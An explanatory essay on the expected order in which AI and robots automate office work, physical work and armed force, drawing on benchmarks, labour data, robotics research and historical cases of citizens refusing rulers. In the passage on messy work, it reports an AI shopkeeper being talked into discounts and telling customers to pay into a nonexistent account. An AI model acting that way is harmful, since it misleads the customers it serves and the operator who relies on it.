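# The order in which AI and robots automate office work, physical work and armed force

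## What is the predicted order, and why would it matter to citizens?

Most writing about automation concerns wages and jobs, but a smaller literature concerns political power. Rulers have always needed many people to keep records, produce goods and carry weapons, which gives those people power because they can refuse. How much of that power citizens lose to machines, and how soon, depends partly on which kinds of work the machines take over first.

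Cognitive automation means machines doing work that a person could do entirely at a computer, such as checking a tax return. Physical automation means machines doing work that requires moving, handling or changing objects. In its simplest form, the usual prediction is that machines will take over office work first, factory work second and armed force last, because cognitive work has become cheap to automate and physical work has not. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, while the robots he cites as evidence of progress fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Robots lack dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects skilfully, as human hands do.

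In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the institute Forethought give several reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. They argue that cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, leave far more data behind when people do them, and involve none of the friction of the real world. They also estimate that AI chips double in computation per dollar about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these rates mean that a fixed budget buys twice as much machine thinking every eight months or so. For robots, they guess at a doubling every one to four years. Finally, a company that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once, but it would take years to build the first few million humanoid robots, even with a perfected design.

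The gap is the time between AI matching people at most office work and robots matching them at most physical work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect such a gap because "Robotics looks farther away than AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The popular advice to learn a trade rests on the same expectation, but confidence in that advice has slipped. Futurism's *Journeyman's End* describes growing fear that manual jobs will be automated next.

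The prediction that armed force will be automated last has less argument behind it, and it is the part of the predicted order most open to challenge. It is an inference from the kind of work involved. Soldiers and police also do physical work, but often in places not set up for machines and among people who resist them, so it seems natural to expect their work to be automated after factory work.

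### Three functions, and the jobs inside them

Administration here means keeping records, applying rules and deciding cases. Production means making, moving and repairing things. Coercion means making people comply by force or the threat of it. Nearly every job mixes cognitive and physical work, so administration is not purely cognitive, and production and coercion are not purely physical.

Many jobs combine desk work with physical work, and some also involve the use of force. A tax inspector spends most of the week on returns and assessments, but also visits restaurants to count the tables and check the till. A court clerk drafts orders and takes charge of sealed exhibits. An electrician works out a fault from a diagram before threading cable through a wall. A farmer needs strength but also, as Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution* notes, knowledge of the seasons and of what each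 seed yields. A patrol officer writes reports and searches databases between arrests. A prison officer watches camera feeds and fills in logs, but also searches cells and breaks up fights.

Machines therefore take over parts of jobs in all three functions at once, and the predicted order is about which function loses most of its people first. Forecasts for individual occupations are shaky, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models of which jobs AI threatens differ widely. A job also does not disappear just because machines do part of it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a period of AI-directed human labour, in which people do manual work under step-by-step instruction from AI, and they think former office workers could double the manual workforce.

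### Leverage, and three ways of refusing

Leverage is the power citizens have over rulers because rulers need their work, taxes, administration or armed service. Citizens use it through non-cooperation, or withholding work or obedience, when they strike, refuse, delay, leak or resign. The possibility that they might do so is often enough to influence rulers.

A strike works by imposing losses. In March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, the city lost its trams, power and water, and Kapp gave up after four days. Many senior civil servants had also refused his orders, so the strike was not the only cause. The same pressure can work slowly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers eventually handed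 back power because the country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that if a walkout barely reduces national output, threatening one gives workers little leverage.

A single official can delay the use of armed force. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. Their helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, beginning at 22:46, because the callers would not say clearly what the flight was for. This delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025). They arrived at 23:40, and by 01:02 enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to demand an end to martial law. Although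 Kim was a soldier, he was doing an official's work when he applied a rule to a request and withheld his approval.

The soldier's refusal that same night is less clear. Won credits Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the building, with telling his troops to stop short of the bridge that leads to it. The government later decorated him for this, but in June 2026 special prosecutors booked him on insurrection charges. *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, 2026) reports that they have evidence that Cho first told his units to take their batons and go in, and countermanded this only around 1 a.m. If they are right, he changed his mind too late to help the lawmakers assemble, though he may well have prevented bloodshed. Officers can also easily claim afterwards that they refused. Kwak Jong-keun, the commander of the special forces,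 said that he too had defied the order to drag lawmakers out, but Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) dates his statement to three days after the decree, which had already failed by then.

Under the predicted order, citizens would lose these forms of non-cooperation one at a time. Refusal by officials would lose its force first, since a ruler with capable software needs fewer of their signatures. Strikes would follow, with clerks' strikes losing their force well before those of dockers or electricians. Soldiers' refusal would still matter after that. If the order were reversed, a ruler with an obedient machine army but human workers could disperse a picket line but would still need somebody to run the power station.

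The Seoul case complicates this sequence. Kim's clearance was a desk task inside an armed operation, and software could take it over long before any robot could force its way into a parliament. Automating office work would therefore remove some of the restraint that people exert on armed force.

### Who has made the connection

The worry predates the current generation of AI. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay in the magazine Quartz that still refers to AIs with the caveat "if they ever exist", starts from armed force. It argues that cheap guns gave ordinary people power over their rulers and that cheap autonomous drones would take it away. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk, in The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise*, start from work instead, and expect elites to abandon democracy once most people have little to sell in the labour market. Slides from the research firm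 NSI (2020) combine the two arguments and describe the mass of people losing value both as workers and as soldiers.

More recent authors consider all the ways the state depends on its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists labour, taxes, administration and military service among the things that tie states to their people. Drago and Laine compare the coming state to one that lives off oil, and Binder expects citizens who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers to lose their influence over government. Hadshar, whom Qureshi interviewed, thinks that elections and the right to strike could formally remain but cease to matter. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy’s old bargain* summarises a similar argument about bargaining power by the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho.

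All of them assume that rulers historically shared power because they needed people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and finds mixed results. There is little support for the idea that armed citizens frightened elites into democracy, because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. There is more support for the idea that rulers traded votes for military service, since most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. The paper also finds support for a link between democracy and employers' need for educated workers, and concludes that automating labour threatens democracies more than automating armies does. That ranking is tentative because there have been few democracies and their history is short. If it holds, what happens to factory and office jobs matters more to citizens than when robot soldiers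 arrive.

### From possible to indispensable

Automation of a task can be divided into four stages: a machine can do the task, the machine is cheaper than a person, organisations have deployed it widely, and no human is indispensable to the work, so nobody is in a position to refuse. People often argue as if the first stage led directly to the last.

Possibility is the weakest of these, because machines have long been able to do skilled physical work. Binder points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. They stayed rare because each needed a human operator, which made them worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Cost can change quickly once the operator is software. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour has to work 1,000 hours to pay for itself. Binder puts this at six weeks if the robot runs day and night;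 at 40 hours a week it would take 25 weeks. Neither figure includes repairs or supervision, and both assume the robot can do the job.

Firms may take years to adopt a machine even when it is cheaper than a worker. Drago and Laine write that regulation, sceptical managers, union pressure or the lack of a competitor that has already switched could hold firms back even in office work, where there is little to install. Binder accepts that such delays will occur but thinks they will postpone the outcome by a few years at most.

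Even after wide deployment, an automated site or force still needs some people, who make up its residual workforce. Small Wars Journal's *Our New Model Robot Armies* predicts that robot forces built with contemporary technology would require large numbers of highly skilled technicians, so fewer people would fight and more would do repairs. Jones and Tonetti's economic model makes the point more generally. It treats production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so more of one task makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. Suppose there are two tasks, in amounts *a* and *b*, and the elasticity is one half, so that output is 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*). With one unit of each, output is a half. If machines then do the first task without limit, output rises towards one but no further, because there is still only one unit of the second task.

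Binder regards such bottlenecks as minor. If people must still do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 can move into it, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That seems right for growth. The people doing that one task would gain leverage because the whole economy would depend on it, but they would also lose leverage because many displaced workers would be available to replace anyone who walked out. How easily they could be replaced would depend largely on how long the task takes to learn. A few hundred technicians may be able to stop an automated port or a drone fleet, but a ruler can pay, watch or intimidate a few hundred people far more easily than a few hundred thousand, and the technicians' interests may differ from those of citizens at large.

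### Two challenges to the order

Drones are the most direct objection to the prediction that armed force will be automated last. Much of the difficulty in automating physical work comes from handling objects without breaking them, which a drone built to crash into its target doesn't need to do. Vision of Humanity counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. The count doesn't separate out drones with human pilots, so it can't show that armies need fewer people. It does show that drone strikes spread very quickly while robots were still learning manual tasks such as folding shirts. The historian James (2023) doesn't put force last either. In this account, machines took over muscle work first and then mental work such as the arithmetic that shop assistants used to do, while the present revolution is perhaps clearest in the military. But a drone cannot handcuff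 anyone or guard a prisoner, and a ruler who wants to govern a population needs both done.

The objection to putting factories second is that they may never need human-like dexterity. Binder argues that production requires it today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A robot does not have to grip a power tool and squeeze the trigger if an engineer can bolt the tool to its arm. Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought disagree, because they think physical tasks are more varied and data on them are expensive to gather. Evidence from current models cannot settle the disagreement, because Binder's claim is about an AI that can do all remote work, and Binder says current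 models are not close to that.

If Binder is right, there would still be a gap, but its length would depend on how fast industry could build robots. Binder's model starts from almost no autonomous robots and reaches tens of millions within a few years.

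## How much office work can AI already do?

The gap starts when AI matches people at most office work. AI had not reached that point by late 2026, although AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software) could finish some computer work that takes a skilled person a week. Agents do best on clean tasks, which come with full instructions and produce a result that someone can check quickly. Much office work is messy. The instructions are incomplete, other people are involved, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

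The best-known measure of what agents can do is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time those who succeed. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results. In simplified form, the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

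According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 (2019) could complete only tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them about three hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

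The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. METR also compares its tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in the time, since experienced employees know a lot about their work that isn't in any written instructions.

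AI has changed software work more than any other office job, especially at AI companies. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings by its own models, the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, though it adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. None of these numbers measures the share of labour that AI has replaced. Anthropic still employs its engineers, who increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it.

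### Tests built from paid work

GPT-5.5 got very different results on two benchmarks based on work that professionals have actually done. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's result with a human professional's. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judged that a paying client would accept GPT-5.5's version of 6.3% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

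The choice of work explains much of the difference. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include animated advertisements, architectural plans and 3D models of jewellery, and the agent has to use professional design software and deliver complete files. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Tax offices and insurers have little need for design skills. The index therefore probably understates how much ordinary administration AI can do, while GDPval, whose tasks are clearly specified in advance, probably overstates it.

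Scores on both kinds of test have risen quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in less than a year. Progress on GDPval is harder to follow because OpenAI left it out of the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called the omission odd. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, ran its own adaptation of GDPval and found Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. On a separate test of projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files, Astra gained about 90 points.

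Routine clerical work may be the closest match to what a government office does. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% for Astra, against 18.1% for the model released two months earlier. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 69% on its own version of the benchmark. The two versions give such different results that neither percentage should be read as the share of clerical work that AI can do.

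In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole profession's work.

### What has happened to office jobs

If AI is replacing office workers, freelancers should be affected early, because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, work history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one, as one would expect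 if AI had narrowed the difference between good and mediocre freelancers. Still, 7% is a small drop given how easily clients can stop hiring freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll data from ADP, a company that processes wages for millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations fared better. The comparison holds conditions at each firm constant, so a bad year for the employer cannot explain the result, but a change affecting particular occupations could. For example, technology firms hired too many programmers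 during the pandemic and later stopped taking on juniors. The 13% is also a relative decline, not a count of jobs lost.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. That gap equals about 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI as one possible cause.

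This design provides weaker evidence of AI's effect than the payroll comparison does. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, but higher interest rates or a correction after pandemic hiring could also have changed it. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and the best models could complete only software tasks that took people a few minutes, so direct replacement can hardly have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. Some employers may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve. The payroll evidence makes an effect on junior hiring plausible, but neither source can show how many of the missing jobs AI accounts for.

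### Why capability runs ahead of replacement

The obstacles to replacing office workers have more to do with the work itself than with access to the technology, which is already widespread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why AI agents do better at work that is easy to check. On a well-defined software task, an agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. Its poor decisions do little harm because the tests expose them. In two such projects, agents produced what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. When the same researcher tried to automate research projects, the main obstacle was the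 agents' poor judgement, as they made bad choices and mistook weak results for good ones. Training widens this gap because developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that runs, but not for choosing a sensible research topic.

METR's November tests show the same weakness in newer models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

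Running a business is messier than either of these tasks, because customers and suppliers react to what the manager does. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Wiblin (2026) describes later trials, including a real shop and a real café in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and a project called the AI Village in which agents organise live events. He considers these trials the best attempts so far to measure the difference between clean and messy work, and the nature of that difference one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. But the trials are weak evidence, since a single café may lose money because of its location, and an event may succeed largely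 because volunteers helped.

Because AI's reliability is uneven, people still have to be involved even where it is usually right. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 95% of them right. The office doesn't know which 500 decisions are wrong, so somebody has to check far more than 500 files. The more reliable an agent must be, the shorter the tasks it can take on, too. If *b* in METR's curve were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of 10 hours at 80% and about 24 minutes at 99%. This only illustrates how steep the drop could be, because METR does not publish a 99% figure, which would take many more tasks to measure.

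The problem eases if errors are predictable. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. An office that learned which tasks were in each group could give the first group to AI and keep the second for people. Having a second AI check the work would be harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, but it passed two to three times as many of the new models' projects as human evaluators did.

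Reliability also affects the cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the human professionals' work was worth about $580 on average. At one acceptable result in six, a client who sent every project to the AI could spend up to $900 on computing for each usable result, plus the cost of checking them all. At one in two, the computing would cost up to $300. Better reliability can therefore make AI much cheaper than a person for work where it wasn't worth using before.

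Liability is the obstacle that better models would do least to remove. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits 923 occupations into 2,087 activities and uses four small AI models to score each activity for technical feasibility and for the harm a mistake would do. Its formula caps the automation score at 0.3 where an error could lead to a lawsuit and sets it to zero where an error could injure or kill. The low scores for high-stakes jobs therefore result largely from the formula's assumptions, and no observed employer behaviour supports the particular limits. The panel's ratings are better evidence. On ambiguous activities, the managers and legal specialists on the panel, who are the people who would answer for a mistake, rated the risks higher than the AI models did. Governments, unlike firms, can change the law on who is responsible when an official decision is wrong.

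### How much of "office first" has come true

Software development has gone furthest through the four stages from possible to indispensable. AI can do most of the coding, companies find it worth paying for, and it is in general use at the leading laboratories, but people still choose the goals and approve the results. In most other office work, AI has reached the first stage for clean tasks but not for messy ones. The prediction that cognitive automation would come early has held up well for what machines can do at a computer, but offices that run without people remain a forecast.

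AI is also getting better at many kinds of office work at once, rather than at one profession after another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved steadily on most of the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Together with the low number of new hires, this suggests that offices would shrink gradually as employers leave posts unfilled. There might never be a mass layoff for workers to strike against, and each year fewer people would be in a position to strike.

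## Why is physical skill harder to automate than office work?

Engineers encountered this difference long before chatbots could draft letters. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

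*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found physical skill harder to automate than reasoning. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level as long as somebody typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

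Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought people do it badly, though nothing did it better before computers. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and acting in the real world.

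He expected faster computers to close most of that gap, and thought ten trillion operations a second would match a whole brain. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain's computing power is 10 to 1,000 times higher than that, and finds that a single modern AI chip falls within that range. Robots are still clumsy, so a shortage of computing power can no longer be the main reason.

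Erdil also points out that the human genome is too small to store physical skills themselves, although *Mind Children* describes a billion years of experience as encoded in the brain's sensory and motor regions. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 100 terabytes. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning. A robot could do without a billion years of experience if it learned as efficiently as a child does, or if it had far more data to make up for learning less efficiently.

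Erdil also suggests a rule of thumb that AI will tend to take over a task early if people differ widely in their ability to do it. People differ little in skills that natural selection has strongly shaped, such as picking up a coin, and they think of these skills as easy. The best mathematicians, by contrast, are far better than the average one. In December 2024 Erdil used this rule to predict that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics, research and programming before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. AI has since begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder notes, but it has not replaced plumbers. The prediction has held up, though chatbots had already made much of it easy to guess by the end of 2024.

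AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. If they look only at the remaining tasks, whatever is hard for people will seem to be easy for machines, and vice versa. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to a comparison of paid jobs, since people can already do all of them.

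The essay's example of computer vision is harder to reconcile with Moravec's paradox. Seeing is as old a skill as moving, and researchers cited it as proof of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. An ancient skill can evidently become easy for machines within a few years. However, vision models were trained on a great many photographs, and nobody has a comparable stock of recorded hand movements.

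### A ranking of jobs by theory

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) turned Erdil's argument into scores for American occupations. The index uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks more than 900 occupations into over 19,000 tasks. Three AI models gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four possible causes of automation. A task scores higher if trained workers differ widely in how well they do it, if many digital examples of it exist, if it needs little tacit knowledge (know-how that people struggle to put into words), and if the human brain has little natural advantage at it.

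An occupation's score is *E* = Σ*ws*/Σ*w*, where *s* is the average of a task's four scores and *w* is 2 for core tasks and 1 for the rest. A job with one core task at 1.5 and one minor task at 0.75 would score 1.25.

Online merchants ranked as the most exposed, followed by logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. Schaal suspects that the ranking of pharmacy technicians is a mistake, because one of the models rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as easy to automate. The five least exposed occupations were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, oilfield labourers and the people who repair furnace linings. Among broad groups, management scored highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest.

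Manual jobs score low partly because Schaal told the models to give 0 points for brain advantage to any task that needs significant physical manipulation, such as plumbing repairs. The index therefore shows what the theory implies for each job but cannot confirm it. It correlates at 0.72 with an earlier index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, but an AI model scored the tasks for that one too. Agriculture's place near the bottom shows another limit of the index, because tractors and combine harvesters replaced most farm workers in rich countries without copying how farmhands worked.

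### The data gap

To learn a task from examples, a robot needs video matched with the commands that moved its motors, and hardly any such recordings existed before researchers began making them. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. As a rough check, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, about the amount of text used to train a large language model. The largest set of robot recordings that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, collected in under a year by many people and robots working at once. If robots added one year of data each year, they would need 100,000 years to match the AI model's data.

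That figure measures the size of the gap, but how soon the gap closes depends on how many robots are recording. It would take ten years with 10,000 robots recording day and night, or one year with 100,000. The robots would also have to do varied work. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million parcels, but that is only about seven seconds per parcel of much the same movement.

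Robots may also need less data than the comparison with chatbots suggests. In late 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence used 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026 a rival, Generalist, announced a model that could do a new task after a single demonstration, according to Understanding AI (2026). Such a model still relies on many earlier recordings, but it needs much less new data for each additional skill.

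Video and simulation are the obvious substitutes for robot recordings. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat pictures, and a video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. Simulation can supply endless practice, and it works well for walking and even backflips. When a robot dances, one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Simulation works badly for handling objects, because friction and slight changes of shape at the point of contact are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. This helps explain why robots learned to dance before they could reliably pick up a can of Coke.

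Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then record what they do. Ambi does this as a business. According to The Robot Report, roboticists are hotly debating whether this approach is better than collecting more training data.

### Force and touch

Handling objects well also requires controlling force, but most current robot models learn only positions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains the classical method using the example of a robot arm writing on a whiteboard. Engineers program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber were attached to it. If we ignore the shock absorber, the force is *F* = *k*(*x*₀ − *x*), where *x*₀ is the arm's target position, *x* is its actual position, and *k* is the spring's stiffness.

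Suppose the board is 2 millimetres closer than the robot expects. With a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre, the pen presses 0.4 newtons harder than intended, about the weight of a small egg. With a stiff spring of 20,000 newtons per metre, the extra force is 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram sack, and it ruins the tip. Engineers therefore make the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. This requires knowing a lot about the task beforehand, which is realistic on a production line but not in an unfamiliar kitchen.

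Newer vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements, mostly learn to go from one pose to the next. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that this had worked better than her team expected, but that even an internet-sized supply of such data would probably not be enough. Robots can partly make up for the lack of force control by moving slowly, which gives them time to correct an error before the force builds up. But a robot has to correct its grip on a slipping bottle before the bottle falls, whereas an office program can take another minute over a form. Slow robots are also expensive to use, since it takes four working at a quarter of human speed to replace one worker.

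People rely on touch to correct their grip as they go. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, and in the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and Brooks argues that no laboratory has built anything comparable.

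The woman with numb fingertips resembles a robot with an excellent mind and poor hands, and she did light the match. Unlike many robots, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the effort in her muscles. Even so, the test suggests that losing fingertip touch slows fine work but doesn't make it impossible.

Brooks's argument about learning is stronger. AI mastered speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures, so they knew which parts of the signal mattered. Nobody has done comparable work for touch. This Week in Robotic Learning's *How robots sense the world* adds that collecting touch data wears out the sensors, and that data from one type of sensor are of little use for another. Still, Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely* reports that Columbia engineers built a robot with pressure sensors that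 can grasp eggs and grapes and turn a hex key around in its hand.

### Breakage, wear and copying

A robot that learns by trial and error breaks things, sometimes including itself, whereas a coding agent can run a faulty program a thousand times with almost no damage. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that such breakage used to happen whenever researchers tried the method on robots with conventional motors, and he designed springier motors that survive the impacts. The risk of damage is one reason developers train robots in simulation, although contact with objects is the least realistic part of simulation.

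Errors also do more harm once a robot is at work. An office can hold a doubtful decision until someone checks it, but when a robot drops a glass, there is no time for anyone to correct the mistake before the glass lands. A legged humanoid robot usually falls over if its motors stop, so the manufacturer Agility Robotics keeps its robots in enclosures, away from human workers.

Robots also wear out. Some of Agility's robots began to collapse when they crouched after a period of use. Understanding AI reports that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with each step, until crouching was enough to disconnect a cable. Such a fault appears only after thousands of steps, so a successful demonstration is little evidence that a robot is free of it. Setting up and maintaining robots is also expensive, and the purchase price has historically been well under half of the total cost.

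The last difference is that a skill learned by one robot can be copied only onto robots that already exist, even though the software is as easy to copy as an office program. Forethought estimates that building a new robot factory takes one to two years. Waymo's driverless taxis already crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but after more than a decade of work they serve only 11 cities.

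### Bodies or minds?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI disagree about which of these obstacles matters most. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because they have "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies". Lee gives more weight to hands, durability and the cost of repairs.

If a robot can do a job when a person controls it remotely but not on its own, its body is good enough and its software is the limitation. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" under human control and that people who blame it are making excuses. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them, when the company's software could not have done it. Binder points out that people have also used remote-controlled machines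 to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

These examples show that a machine can do skilled work, but not that it can work all day at a reasonable cost. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that lets a person control a humanoid robot's whole body. Even with a person in control, the hardware limited how long the robot could work, because its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes.

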